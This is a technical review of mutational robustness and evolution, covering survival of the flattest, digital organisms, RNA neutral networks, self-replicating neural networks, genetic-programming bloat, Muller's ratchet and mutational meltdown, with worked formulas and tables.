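Many mutations are neither harmless nor lethal. A smoother model lets fitness fall away from the best genotype in the shape of a bell curve (a Gaussian) with height *f*. Genotypes vary in *d* dimensions, and each mutation moves the offspring a random distance in all of them. Harris gives the growth rate at which a population on such a peak settles:

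$$\lambda = f\left(\frac{2}{2+v+\sqrt{v^2+4v}}\right)^{d/2}$$

Here *v* is the square of the typical mutation size divided by the peak's width. Without mutation, *v* is zero and the population grows at the full rate *f*.

Suppose there are ten dimensions and two peaks, one of height 10 and the other of height 1 but ten times as wide. If mutations are as large as the narrow peak is wide, *v* is 1 for the narrow peak and 0.01 for the broad one. For the narrow peak, the expression in brackets is 0.382 and its fifth power is 0.0081, which gives a growth rate of about 0.08. For the broad peak, the expression is 0.905 and the growth rate is about 0.61. The population on the lower peak grows more than seven times as fast, although its best genotype is a tenth as fit.

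| Mutation size, as a share of the narrow peak's width | Growth rate, narrow peak of height 10 | Growth rate, broad peak of height 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 6.07 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 2.87 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.61 |

The broad peak overtakes the narrow one when mutations reach about 52 per cent of the narrow peak's width. If the heights were actual numbers of offspring, both populations would already be shrinking at that point. Each extra dimension adds another way for a mutation to miss the peak. With mutations as large as the narrow peak's width, the narrow peak wins in five dimensions or fewer and the broad one in six or more.

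The formula assumes that mutation from one genotype to another is as likely as the reverse. Harris considers this reasonable for DNA but not for AI systems that design their successors, since design runs in one direction and may never reach a steady state.

### Digital organisms

In 2001 Claus Wilke, Christoph Adami and colleagues tested the prediction on digital organisms, short computer programs that copy themselves with errors and compete for processor time. They evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors for 1,000 generations, one at 0.5 mutations per genome per copy and the other at 2. They picked the 12 pairs that differed most in replication speed. In all 12, the strain evolved at the lower mutation rate replicated at least 50 per cent faster than its partner, and in two it was more than ten times as fast.

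The researchers made the partners compete in populations of 3,600 at a range of mutation rates. The fast strain won every contest at low rates, but at high rates the slow strain drove it to extinction in all 12 pairs.

Digital organisms become robust to mutation even when their genomes cannot grow, but they usually become slower. Wilke and Adami think the organisms recode their instructions in a more fault-tolerant form, which can involve adding redundancy and giving up highly optimised functions. Edlund and Adami, in *Evolution of robustness in digital organisms*, followed this process along lines of descent and found that in many cases up to 30 per cent of mutations became neutral. The effects of mutations also became more independent of one another, which they interpret as a sign of looser links between vital parts of the genome.

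Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005), in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, repeated the competitions and found that the result depended partly on the random initial priority the software gives each organism so that they don't all start copying at once. The original team had drawn one set of priorities for each pair and reused it in every competition. When Comas and colleagues drew a new set for each competition, 11 pairs still switched to the robust strain as mutation increased, and one showed no clear pattern. The average critical rate rose from 1.39 to 2.05 mutations per genome. The rate increased in eight pairs, stayed the same in two, and fell from 3.5 to 0.5 in one.

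Comas and colleagues doubted that the effect could occur in RNA viruses, which usually undergo about one mutation per genome or fewer. They took one mutation per genome as roughly the error threshold, so a virus would lose its genetic information before its mutation rate was high enough to favor robustness. But this critical rate depends on how much the two competitors differ in speed and robustness, and in Wilke and Adami's example it is only 0.48. Averages from 11 pairs of computer programs, chosen because the programs in each pair differed greatly in speed, are a poor guide to the critical rate for two similar viruses.

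### Viroids and a virus

Viroids are strands of RNA that infect plants and contain no genes for proteins. In 2006 Codoñer and colleagues compared two viroid species. *On the possible role of robustness in the evolution of infectious diseases* describes one as reproducing slowly but keeping its predicted folded shape after many single mutations, and the other as faster but more brittle. When both infected the same plants under ordinary conditions, the brittle viroid did better. When the researchers exposed the plants to short-wave ultraviolet light, which causes mutations in viroids, the robust one did better.

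Species may differ in other ways that matter under ultraviolet light, and a predicted shape is only an indirect measure of how much harm mutations do. Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007) argue in *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses* that direct proof requires showing that the winner depends on the mutation rate and measuring the average effect of mutations in each competitor.

The researchers compared two populations of vesicular stomatitis virus. Population A came from an artificial DNA copy of the viral genome, and population B from a natural isolate. A single clone of each adapted to the same hamster cells for about 100 generations. The researchers estimated the fitness of 1,000 individuals per population from the size of the patches of dead cells they produced. Population A contained the fittest individuals and a long tail of very unfit ones, while B's individuals clustered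 around intermediate values. B's sequences were about twice as variable as A's, so a low mutation rate is unlikely to explain B's narrow spread in fitness.

In ordinary competition, A won. With 5-fluorouracil, the mutagen from the tobacco mosaic virus experiment, B did better against A as the dose increased, and B won above about 30 micrograms per millilitre. A second mutagen also helped B against A. Simulations that used only the measured fitness of individuals predicted that A would win, so individual fitness alone could not explain B's success.

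To measure robustness, the researchers bred 24 lines from each population for about 25 generations, passing each line through a single individual at every transfer so that selection could remove few harmful mutations. On average, a harmful mutation reduced fitness by 44 per cent in A and 6 per cent in B. The rate at which harmful mutations arose did not differ significantly between the two populations.

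B's copying enzyme might also have been better at keeping the mutagen out. Mutation frequency rose about fivefold in A and threefold in B, which is consistent with this. But B won even though its sequences still contained more mutations than A's after treatment. The experiment's main limit is that B was already robust before treatment. Sanjuán and colleagues showed that selection can favour existing robustness, but left open whether a fragile virus would become robust under treatment. If it did, this would be another way for viruses to resist mutagenic drugs.

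### Neural networks that copy themselves

In most artificial systems the experimenter sets the mutation rate, but Shvartzman and Ram (2024), in *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, built neural networks that make their own copying errors. Each network has a 100-bit genotype, which a separate, fixed network translates into program code describing its architecture and training settings. Each network learns two tasks from examples: recognising handwritten digits and copying genotypes. Its accuracy on the digits determines its expected number of offspring, and its offspring's genotypes are its attempts to copy its own. Offspring whose code does not run do not survive. Offspring do not inherit learned weights, so only the architecture and training settings evolve.

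The researchers evolved 1,000 networks for 6,000 generations. Lethal mutations became rarer, neutral and slightly harmful ones became more common, and average robustness rose. They interpret this as evidence for survival of the flattest.

The evidence is weaker than in the virus experiment, because fast and robust strains did not compete at different mutation rates. Robustness also rose together with fitness, so the overall trend shows no trade-off between them. Fewer lethal mutations mean more surviving offspring, which raises fitness directly. The mutation rate also fell, from between 2 and 7 errors per copy in the first 15 generations to about 0.04 at the end, so the pressure for robustness must have weakened.

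One mutation shows how performance on a task can conflict with reproduction. In generation 805, a network appeared in which a layer previously used for copying had switched to recognising digits. Its accuracy rose from 93 to 96 per cent, but its copying errors rose from fewer than 0.02 to 5.5 per genotype. Only 6 per cent of its offspring could survive, compared with more than 99 per cent for its parent. Selection for accuracy alone would have favoured the mutant, but multiplying accuracy by survival gives it a fitness of about 0.06, down from 0.93 for its parent. One of its few surviving offspring carried six further mutations, which together restored the copying layer and left accuracy at 94 per cent. Three of these mutations later spread through the whole population.

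### Robustness as a component of fitness

Tejero, Marín and Montero (2011), in *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest*, argue that robustness is a component of fitness, just as replication speed is, and that selection favours whichever type has the higher product of the two. They therefore reject the contrast with survival of the fittest that the phrase "survival of the flattest" suggests.

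The simplest model Tejero and colleagues use is Eigen's, in which a master sequence of 20 symbols replicates at rate 10 and its mutants replicate at rate 2. All the mutants' offspring count as mutants, so mutants produce more mutants at the full rate of 2. If copying is 95 per cent accurate per symbol, about 36 per cent of the master's copies are exact, so it produces exact copies at rate 3.6 and outcompetes the mutants. At 90 per cent accuracy, that rate falls to 1.2 and the mutants take over. The two rates are equal at the error threshold, about 92.3 per cent accuracy. Selection still operates below this accuracy, but it favours the mutants. Tejero and colleagues conclude that an error catastrophe is a special case of survival of the flattest.

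In another model, two populations compete, each with a master and its mutants. A's master replicates at rate 10 and its mutants at 6. B's master, which is more robust than A's, replicates at 8 and its mutants at 5. A wins when the error rate is below about 2.8 per cent per symbol, and B wins between 2.8 and 4.1 per cent. Above 4.1 per cent A wins again, but its master has disappeared and only its mutants remain.

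Counting robustness as part of fitness makes the theory consistent, but it doesn't help a designer who wanted the fast replicator. Replication speed may reflect performance on the designer's task, while robustness reflects only how well the genotype withstands mutation.

### When steep peaks win

A lineage can gain from fragile copying if its failed copies help the rest of the lineage, rather than simply being lost as assumed so far. Colizzi and Hogeweg (2014), in *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies*, found an example by simulating RNA strands on a grid, where a strand that folds into a particular shape can copy its neighbours. At 1.5 errors per 100 symbols, 53 per cent of copies contained at least one mutation. The population evolved a steep peak rather than a flat one, with a single master sequence and mostly non-viable mutants. Some of these mutants could not be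 copied but could copy other strands, and the system depended on them. This arrangement quickly outcompeted genotypes with many neutral mutations.

A changing environment can also favour mutations that alter behaviour. Canino-Koning, Wiser and Ofria (2019), in *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration*, evolved digital organisms under conditions that changed in cycles. The organisms' genomes came to have many mutations that changed their behaviour, although purely harmful mutations remained rare. Such a lineage tolerates mutation without preserving one particular function.

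### Code growth in genetic programming

Genetic programming evolves computer programs, usually represented as trees of operations. It varies them mainly by crossover, which replaces a branch of one program with a branch from another. The programs tend to keep growing after their scores have stopped improving much, a problem known as bloat. Much of the extra code has no effect. For example, a program may multiply the result of a long calculation by zero.

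In 1995 Peter Nordin and Wolfgang Banzhaf proposed that useless code protects useful code. Crossover typically cuts a program once, however long it is, so padding makes the cut less likely to hit working code. If 90 per cent of offspring come from crossover and any cut in working code is fatal, a program of 20 working instructions leaves 10 per cent of its offspring intact. Adding 20 useless instructions raises the share to 55 per cent, and adding 180 raises it to 91 per cent. All three versions get the same score from the evaluator, but the longer ones leave more working descendants. Shortening the working code also makes a fatal cut less likely, so this kind of selection can make the useful part more compact while the whole program grows.

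Padding a program with useless symbols protects it only if mutation makes a fixed number of changes per program. If every symbol has its own chance of error, as in Eigen's model, padding doesn't change the expected number of errors in the working part.

Bloat has at least three other explanations. William Langdon and Riccardo Poli pointed out that far more long programs than short ones achieve any given score, so a search that only maintains its current score will tend to find longer programs. Terence Soule and James Foster proposed a removal bias. A deletion is harmless only if it fits inside useless code, but an insertion there can be any size, so the offspring that still work are longer on average. Stephen Dignum and Poli later argued that crossover produces many tiny programs that score badly, so the parents of each generation are larger than average.

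These mechanisms can operate together, and observing growth is not enough to tell which one is responsible. Langdon and Poli found bloat in systems that used mutation without crossover, so the surplus of tiny programs that crossover produces cannot be the whole explanation. Padding could still protect working code in those systems if each mutation changes one part of a program regardless of its length. A direct test would compare programs with the same working code but different amounts of padding, and count how many working descendants each leaves.

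### The cost to the stated task

An evaluator controls only part of the selection criterion. If it awards copies in proportion to score, selection favours lineages with the highest product of score and the share of offspring that still work. That share matters more as the mutation rate rises. Suppose a lineage can cut its share of lethal mutations from 0.4 to 0.2 by accepting a lower score. By Wilke and Adami's formula, at 0.1 mutations per copy, selection favours the change only if the score falls by less than 2 per cent. The limit rises to 33 per cent at 2 mutations per copy and 63 per cent at 5.

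A lineage can therefore get worse at its stated task while the evaluator stays the same and selection works as usual. The resulting program may be easier for engineers to modify, but tolerance of random edits does not guarantee tolerance of unusual inputs or hardware faults. Lowering the mutation rate restores the faster strain's advantage only if that strain still exists. In the digital competitions, the faster strain had died out at high mutation rates, so restoring it would have required evolving it again or copying it from an archive of earlier variants.

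## Neutral networks: how a function persists while its code changes

A lineage can become more robust without giving up performance if many genotypes perform equally well. A neutral network is a set of equally fit genotypes connected by single mutations, so a lineage can move between any two of them without losing fitness.

### How RNA can change its sequence and keep its fold

Much of the theory comes from work on RNA, because computers can predict how a short strand folds. A strand is a chain made from four kinds of base, A, C, G and U. It folds back on itself, and G pairs with C, A with U and, more weakly, G with U. The pattern of pairs, called the secondary structure, strongly affects what the molecule can do, so researchers treat the sequence of bases as the genotype and the secondary structure as the phenotype.

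Sequences far outnumber structures. In *Robustness and evolvability*, Wagner (2007) puts the number of structures at roughly 1.8ⁿ for strands of *n* bases, compared with 4ⁿ sequences. For strands of 30 bases, that is an average of about 25 billion sequences per structure, but the sequences are distributed very unevenly. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* reports that among 30-base strands made only of G and C, about a tenth of the structures account for more than 93 per cent of the sequences.

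A G–C pair can become an A–U pair without ever breaking. The C mutates to U, leaving a G–U pair, which still holds, and then the G mutates to A. By repeating such steps along the strand and changing unpaired bases in between, a lineage can replace most of its sequence. A mailing-list post headed *SCI:ALIFE* describes computer searches in which every step had to take the sequence further from the original without altering the structure. About 20 per cent of these paths continued until every base was different. Schuster, Fontana and colleagues found in *From Sequences to Shapes and Back* that sequences with the same structure are scattered at random among all possible sequences, and that extensive neutral networks run through the whole space.

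Single mutations that preserve a structure cannot reach every sequence that has it. Turning a G–C pair into C–G one base at a time would require passing through G–G or C–C, which do not pair. A structure with six pairs therefore has 2⁶ = 64 separate groups of sequences, and a lineage that makes one change at a time stays in the group where it started.

### The distribution of a large population

In 1999 van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen, in *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness*, worked out how a large population spreads over a neutral network. Suppose each genotype has *K* possible mutations. Those that keep it on the network lead to its neutral neighbours. An offspring carries one random mutation with probability μ, and any offspring that falls off the network leaves almost no descendants. Let *xₛ* be the share of the functional population with genotype *s*. At equilibrium, mutation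 shrinks every genotype's numbers by the same factor λ before reproduction makes up the loss:

$$\lambda x_s=(1-\mu)\,x_s+\frac{\mu}{K}\sum_{t\sim s}x_t$$

The sum runs over the neutral neighbours of *s*. Collecting the terms in *xₛ* gives

$$\sum_{t\sim s}x_t=\rho\,x_s$$

where ρ is the same for every genotype. A genotype's share is thus proportional to the combined share of its neighbours. Adding up this equation over all genotypes counts each *xₜ* once for every neighbour that *t* has, so the left side becomes the population's average number of neutral neighbours. The right side becomes ρ, because the shares add up to 1.

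The adjacency matrix of a network has a 1 for every pair of genotypes that are neighbours and a 0 for every other pair. The shares form an eigenvector of this matrix, with eigenvalue ρ. On a connected network, the principal eigenvector, which belongs to the largest eigenvalue, is the only one whose entries are all positive. The population's distribution is therefore the principal eigenvector, and its average number of neutral neighbours is the largest eigenvalue, or spectral radius. Neither depends on the mutation rate or on how much fitter the functional genotypes are.

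In a simple network of five genotypes, the only four-bit strings that work are 0000 and the four strings that contain a single 1. Each string has four possible mutations. All four are harmless to 0000, but each of the other working strings has only one harmless mutation, which turns it back into 0000. A population spread evenly over the network would average (4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5 = 1.6 neutral neighbours.

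If the central string makes up a share *c* of the population and each outer string a share *o*, the equilibrium condition gives ρ*c* = 4*o* and ρ*o* = *c*, so ρ² = 4 and ρ = 2. The central string is then twice as common as any outer string and makes up a third of the population. The table shows what happens to 600 individuals in one round of mutation, with μ = 0.4.

| | Number before | Copied without mutation | Arriving by mutation | Number after |
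|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 200 | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| Each outer string | 100 | 60 | 20 | 80 |

A fifth of the population dies, but the ratio remains two to one. At this equilibrium, half of all possible mutations are harmless, compared with 40 per cent if the population were spread evenly. All five strings score the same on any test of their function, and the central string becomes more common only because more of its mutant offspring survive.

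How common a genotype becomes depends on how many neutral neighbours it has and on those neighbours' own connections. Smerlak (2021), in *Neutral quasispecies evolution and the maximal entropy random walk*, shows this with a word game the biologist John Maynard Smith devised in 1970. Four-letter English words count as functional genotypes, and changing one letter counts as a mutation, so WORD can become GENE through WORE, GORE and GONE. SAYS and SEED both have 21 neighbours, but SAYS is 10,000 times as common at equilibrium.

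### The RNA test and the effect of population size

Van Nimwegen and his co-authors tested their theorem on RNA strands of 18 bases, using a hairpin-like structure with six pairs. They studied one of the 64 groups. About 3 million sequences in it could form the required pairs, but most would fold more stably in some other way. The sequences that folded correctly formed two networks, and the simulations used the larger one, with 51,028 sequences.

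Each sequence has 54 possible mutations (18 bases, with three alternatives for each). On average, 12.0 of these were neutral, meaning they preserved the structure, with a range of 1 to 24. The network's spectral radius was about 15.7. In simulations with 10,000 strands, the average number of neutral mutations per strand converged to this value, whether the population started from a sequence with 5 or one with 24. Thus 29 per cent of possible mutations were neutral, compared with the 22 per cent expected if the population were spread evenly across the network.

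The result depended on the number of new mutants per generation, which is the population size *M* multiplied by the mutation rate μ. The average was close to 12.0 when *M*μ was below 1, and it rose with *M*μ until it levelled off at about 15.7 when *M*μ reached roughly 500. At one mutation per ten copies, an *M*μ of 500 requires a population of 5,000 strands.

A small population gains no extra robustness because it almost always consists of copies of a single genotype. If a mutation breaks the function, the mutant dies and intact copies take its place. A fragile genotype loses more offspring this way, but no more robust genotype is present to benefit. If a mutation is neutral, the mutant's descendants have a chance of 1/*M* of eventually replacing the rest of the population. The whole population then moves to a neighbouring genotype, and it is just as likely to move back. In the long run,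 it therefore spends equal time at every genotype on the network. In the five-string example, a small population would average 1.6 neutral neighbours instead of 2.

A large population becomes more robust but explores less of the network. Smerlak analysed the same RNA structure with a later version of the folding software, which gave a network of 17,557 sequences. The population concentrated in a well-connected core, which made it only as diverse as one spread evenly over about 3,972 sequences. Single mutations from the whole network could reach 357 other structures, but only 198 of them could be reached from the core that held 90 per cent of the population.

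In the word game, the path from OPUS to ARTS runs through a narrow chain of poorly connected words. Populations of 100 completed it more often than populations of 1,000, which tended to get trapped in the network's core. A large population may therefore be unlikely to follow a neutral path even when one exists.

### A laboratory test on proteins

The first experimental test came from Bloom, Lu and colleagues (2007), in *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations*. They gave bacteria the gene for a cytochrome P450, an enzyme that adds oxygen to other molecules, and introduced an average of 1.4 random mutations per gene each generation. A mutant passed selection if it kept at least 75 per cent of the parent enzyme's total activity, and higher activity gave no further advantage.

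In each of 22 small populations, the researchers tested one mutant per generation for 25 generations. If the mutant passed, it became the parent of the next generation, and if it failed, they kept the old gene. In one large population, they tested 435 mutants per generation for 15 generations and pooled all that passed. The test and the mutation rate were the same for the small and large populations.

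At the end, 50 per cent of new mutants from the large population still worked, compared with 39 per cent from the small ones. Proteins from the large population also withstood heat and chemical damage better. This suggests that extra stability helped them tolerate mutations, since many mutations make a protein less stable, and a more stable protein can absorb more of them before it fails. From these measurements, Bloom and colleagues estimated that about 35 per cent of mutations are harmless on average across the enzyme's network, and that a large population should settle at about 51 per cent. They ran the large population only once because they expected its evolution to be nearly deterministic.

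A neutral network does not preserve performance beyond what selection requires. The enzyme's ancestor had been engineered for activity well above what the experiment would require. In preparation for the experiment, the researchers let it evolve for 16 generations under a pass-or-fail test, and its activity, stability and abundance in the cell all fell. Most random changes make an enzyme worse, so under such a test any surplus performance decays towards the pass mark.

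Perhaps few natural populations are large enough for the full effect. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the product of population size and mutation rate is 10 to 100 for a typical bacterial protein. That is enough for some extra robustness, but the full gain in the RNA simulations required a product of about 500. Many viruses probably have much higher values, while humans and other multicellular organisms probably have values too low for any gain. Robustness in nature may also have other causes. *Mutational robustness and the role of buffer genes in evolvability* describes an unresolved debate over whether selection produces it or it is a by-product of how biological systems are built. In a network of interacting proteins, for example, most proteins have few partners, so losing one often does little harm.

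### When robustness does not evolve

Altenberg (2015), in *Fundamental Properties of the Evolution of Mutational Robustness*, proved that populations become more robust than the average genotype on their network if three conditions hold. The 1999 analysis had not proved this in general. Mutation between any two genotypes must be equally likely in both directions, genotypes off the network must have zero fitness, and those on it must differ in robustness. The third condition is needed because, if every genotype on the network has the same number of neutral neighbours, there is no more robust region for the population to occupy.

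If mutation favours one direction, a population can become less robust to mutation than the average living genotype. In one of Altenberg's counterexamples, genotype A mutates only to B, B only to C, and C only to A. A and B work equally well, but C is dead. All of A's mutations are harmless and all of B's are fatal, so averaged over the two, half of mutations are harmless. Because no living genotype mutates into A, B gradually replaces it until nearly the whole population is B and nearly every mutation is fatal. This matters for programs that edit their successors, because deliberate edits may be more likely in one direction than in the other.

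The layout of the network also determines how much protection robustness can give. Altenberg compares two networks of 64 genotypes, each with one lethal genotype. In one, the genotypes are the possible triplets of DNA bases. In the other, they are versions of a genome with 1 to 64 copies of a gene, and each mutation adds or removes one copy. Mutation reduces average fitness 44 times as much in the triplet network. A triplet is never more than three mutations from the lethal one, but a genome can be dozens of mutations from the lethal copy number, in which case most of its near descendants are safe too.

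"House-of-cards" mutation is the other extreme, in which a mutant's genotype is drawn at random, independently of its parent's. The parent's position on the network then does not protect its mutant offspring, so robustness cannot evolve. Rewriting a program from scratch would have the same effect, unless the rewriting process restores the function.

The finding that robustness does not depend on the mutation rate also has a narrow basis. Altenberg traces it to the assumption that fitness has only two levels, functional and dead. If functional genotypes differ in fitness and each offspring undergoes at most one mutation, robustness prevents a larger proportion of the potential damage when the mutation rate is higher.

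Recombination strengthens the effect. Mixing two functional sequences produces one that lies between them, which is more likely to work if the sequences around it also work. Szöllősi and Derényi (2008), in *The Effect of Recombination on the Neutral Evolution of Genetic Robustness*, calculated equilibria on random networks of 200 genotypes. Without recombination, the population on one type of network had 1.7 times the average number of neutral neighbours. This rose to 2.0 times when recombination was as frequent as mutation, and 3.0 times when it was a hundred times as frequent. They also note that only the nearby part of the network influences a real population, since exploring the rest takes far longer.

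### Robustness and later adaptation

Wagner found that robustness can limit adaptation in individual RNA sequences, because a mutation that changes nothing cannot improve anything, but that the same is not true of structures. He examined 75,000 sequences of 30 bases, each with a different structure. Sequences with more neutral neighbours had fewer distinct new structures within one mutation. But structures that were more robust on average gave access to more new structures across their whole networks. Part of this second result follows from his method, which gave common structures higher estimates. The networks were too large to search completely, so he multiplied the number of new structures near 100 sampled sequences by how common the original structure was.

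His simulations do not have this problem. He started populations of 500 identical sequences, some with a common, robust structure and others with a rare, fragile one, and let every sequence mutate once per generation. After ten generations, the robust populations could reach an average of 2,118 different structures with one mutation, compared with 874 for the fragile ones. Fewer of their mutants had died, so they had spread over more sequences, and different sequences have different neighbours. But robustness did little to help a search find one particular structure. The time this took depended more on how common the target was than on where the search started.

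*Mutational robustness can facilitate adaptation* (Draghi, Parsons and colleagues, 2010) uses a model to work out when robustness speeds up adaptation. In the model, a share *q* of mutations is neutral. The rest lead to one of the *K* phenotypes that the genotype can reach, out of *P* in total, and a neutral mutation gives the genotype a new random set of *K*. The environment then changes so that one of the *P* phenotypes becomes the fittest. Genotypes one mutation away from this phenotype arise at a rate proportional to *qK*/*P*, and each of them produces it at a rate proportional to (1 − *q*)/*K*. More robustness (a higher *q*) increases the first rate and decreases the second.

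Robustness only slows adaptation if every genotype can mutate into every phenotype, but if each can reach only a few, adaptation is fastest at an intermediate level of robustness. RNA strands of 40 bases clearly fit the second case. Each sequence can reach about 19 structures (*K*) out of more than 60,000 (*P*), so it has less than one chance in 3,000 of being one mutation away from a particular structure. A population without neutral variety could take a very long time to find that structure. Robustness helps less in larger populations and at higher mutation rates, because these already produce enough variety to find the new phenotype quickly.

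*Robustness promotes evolvability of thermotolerance in an RNA virus*, a laboratory study, reports a positive effect. Draghi and colleagues caution that comparing a robust strain with a fragile one is not enough to establish how robustness affects evolvability. If evolvability is highest at intermediate robustness, such a comparison could show a positive or a negative effect, depending on which two strains the experimenters choose.

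### Keeping one function while gaining others

These results mostly concern replacing one phenotype with another, since each new structure Wagner counts near a network takes the place of the old one. Schuster and Fontana (1998), in *Chance and Necessity in Evolution*, report that every common RNA structure is within a few mutations of any random sequence. This makes new structures easy to find, but a lineage that must keep its original structure cannot use them unless another copy or part of its code still does the old job.

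A lineage has fewer neutral paths when the same code performs two functions. Suppose 29 per cent of mutations leave one function intact, as in the large RNA populations, and the same share independently leaves the second intact. Only about 8 per cent of mutations then preserve both. If each function has its own stretch of code, a mutation damages at most one of them, and 29 per cent of mutations are still harmless.

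Whether separate code also loses fewer offspring depends on how mutations occur. With one mutation per offspring, 71 per cent of offspring lose a function if the code is separate and 92 per cent if it is shared. But if every symbol has its own chance of error and separate code is twice as long, it gets twice as many errors. For every 100 errors in the shared code, about 92 of them harmful, the separate code has 200, about 142 of them harmful.

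Spare parts can protect an old function while a new one develops, but identical spares may offer little variety. Whitacre and Bender (2009), in *Degenerate neutrality creates evolvable fitness landscapes*, modelled a fleet of vehicles, each able to do two types of task. In the redundant version, the vehicles came in groups with identical abilities. In the other version, their abilities only partly overlapped, which biologists call degeneracy. Replacing vehicles one at a time while the fleet still did its job gave the degenerate version access to far more distinct phenotypes, sometimes orders of magnitude more. The model counted fleets that failed the current test as possible sources of new abilities, so this result measures variety rather than usefulness.

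Mutations that give an enzyme a new ability often make it less stable. Bloom and colleagues cite experiments in which extra stability allowed proteins to accept such mutations and still fold. A large population that has become more robust on its neutral network may therefore be able to gain a new function without losing the old one. The new function must then be selected for too, because otherwise a mutation that destroys it is neutral.

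## Small populations and untested functions: how objectives are lost by chance

Chance can eliminate a function from a small population even while selection favours it. Suppose a population has five individuals of one type and five of another, all equally fit, and each of ten offspring has a randomly chosen parent. The offspring will be split five and five only about a quarter of the time. Over many generations, these chance changes, called genetic drift, add up until one type has replaced the other.

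### The nearly neutral rule

A new mutation starts in one individual and eventually either disappears or spreads to the whole population. If it is neutral, its chance of spreading is 1/*N* in a population of *N*, as on a neutral network. If it changes fitness by a proportion *s*, the chance also depends on selection. Mawass, Matheson and colleagues (2026), in *Extinction vortices are driven more by a shortage of beneficial mutations*, use a standard formula, which for a population with *N* copies of each gene is

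$$p=\frac{1-e^{-s}}{1-e^{-Ns}}$$

Harmful mutations have a negative *s*. The table applies the formula to a mutation that lowers fitness by 0.1 per cent.

| Population size | Chance of spreading if neutral | Chance of spreading if harmful | Harmful chance as a share of neutral chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 105 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,717 | 58% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 22 million | 0.05% |

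Selection therefore has almost no effect on a fitness difference much smaller than 1/*N*. In 1973 the geneticist Tomoko Ohta proposed that many mutations are nearly neutral in this sense, so large populations eliminate them and small ones accumulate them.

Chance also eliminates beneficial mutations. A mutation that raises fitness by 1 per cent has only about a 1 per cent chance of spreading, even in a very large population, because it usually disappears while it is still rare.

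Here *N* is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift. It can be far below the number of individuals. If a population has 10,000 members for nine generations and ten members in the next, its effective size over those ten generations is the harmonic mean of the ten sizes, about 99.

### Muller's ratchet

Muller's ratchet is the repeated loss of the least mutated class in a population. Each loss is called a click. The ratchet operates when each offspring copies a single parent, because a lineage then cannot lose a harmful mutation unless a later mutation reverses it.

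In 1978 John Haigh calculated how many mutation-free individuals a population should contain. Etheridge, Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger (2007), in *How often does the ratchet click?*, set out his argument. Suppose each mutation lowers fitness by a proportion *s*, each offspring gains *U* new mutations on average, and the number of mutations per individual follows a Poisson distribution with mean *m*. Selection reduces the mean to *m*(1 − *s*), and new mutations raise it to *m*(1 − *s*) + *U*. The mean stops changing when *m* = *U*/*s*. A Poisson distribution with this mean gives a share e^(−*U*/*s*) of individuals with no mutations, so their expected number is

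$$n_0=Ne^{-U/s}$$

The table uses *N* = 10,000 and *s* = 0.02.

| New harmful mutations per offspring (*U*) | Average number carried | Expected individuals with none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 3,679 |
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 821 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 67 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.5 |

The mutation-free class is most likely to be lost when mutations are only mildly harmful. At *U* = 0.1, about 1,350 individuals would have no mutations if each mutation reduced fitness by 5 per cent, but fewer than one if each reduced it by 1 per cent.

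Even a class of 67 individuals can still die out by chance. Heinzel, Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger (2026), in *A small noise approximation for Muller's Ratchet*, simulated populations of 10,000, with 1,000 runs for each combination of *s* and *U*. With *s* = 0.02 and *U* = 0.092, the expected number of mutation-free individuals is 100, but the last of them disappeared after an average of 416 generations. Reducing *U* to 0.073 raised the expected number to 251 and the average time to loss to 2,266 generations.

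Another combination, *s* = 0.1 and *U* = 0.46, also gives an expected 100 mutation-free individuals, but this class lasted ten times as long, 4,142 generations. Selection restores a depleted class faster when *s* is larger, so there is less time for the class to be lost by chance. Heinzel and colleagues therefore consider the product of *s* and *n*₀, which is 2 when *s* = 0.02 and 10 when *s* = 0.1. Clicks become rare when this product is well above 1.

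At *s* = 0.02, about 34 clicks halve the fitness of the best remaining individuals. This would take about 14,000 generations if every click took 416.

### Population size and the critical mutation rate

Wilke points out that the error threshold, unlike Muller's ratchet, exists even in an infinite population. Population size can still change the mutation rate at which a population loses its fittest type. Aston, Channon and colleagues measured this with a genetic algorithm in *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size* (2013). They used strings of 30 symbols and a fitness landscape with a high, narrow peak and a lower, broader one. Half the population started on each peak. They defined a peak's critical mutation rate as the rate at which 95 per cent of runs lost that peak within 10,000 generations.

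With 100 individuals, the critical rate was 1.08 per cent per symbol for the high peak and 1.85 per cent for the broad one. For large populations, the fitted curves level off at about 1.22 and 2.18 per cent. Population size had the strongest effect on the critical rate in populations of 100 or fewer. At 20 individuals, the fitted curve for the high peak gives a critical rate of about 0.55 per cent.

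Comas and colleagues had found that population size made little difference in digital organisms, but their smallest populations had 250 members. At that size, the curve for the high peak is already within 3 per cent of its limit, so the two results are compatible. The exact rates depend on the length of the run, since a longer run allows more time for a peak to be lost by chance.

### Mutational meltdown

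So far the population has had a fixed size. If harmful mutations reduce the number of surviving offspring, the population eventually shrinks. Drift then becomes stronger, more harmful mutations spread, and the population shrinks further. Biologists call this feedback mutational meltdown.

In *The extinction time under mutational meltdown driven by high mutation rates*, Lansch-Justen, Cusseddu and colleagues (2022) divide mutational meltdown into three phases. In one example, the environment supports at most 1,000 individuals, and an individual without mutations leaves two offspring on average. Each offspring gains an average of one new mutation, and each mutation lowers fitness by 0.5 per cent.

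By their formulas, the expected number of mutation-free individuals falls below one after about seven generations. The ratchet then clicks repeatedly, but the population stays at 1,000 because it still produces more offspring than the environment can support. The population starts to shrink when the average individual carries about 138 mutations and leaves only one offspring. This takes at least another 130 generations, since mutation adds only about one per individual each generation. The population then dies out in about 53 generations.

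Increasing the population size delays extinction only a little under these conditions. In the simulations, the time to extinction grew only with the logarithm of the maximum population size, but was roughly inversely proportional to the mutation rate.

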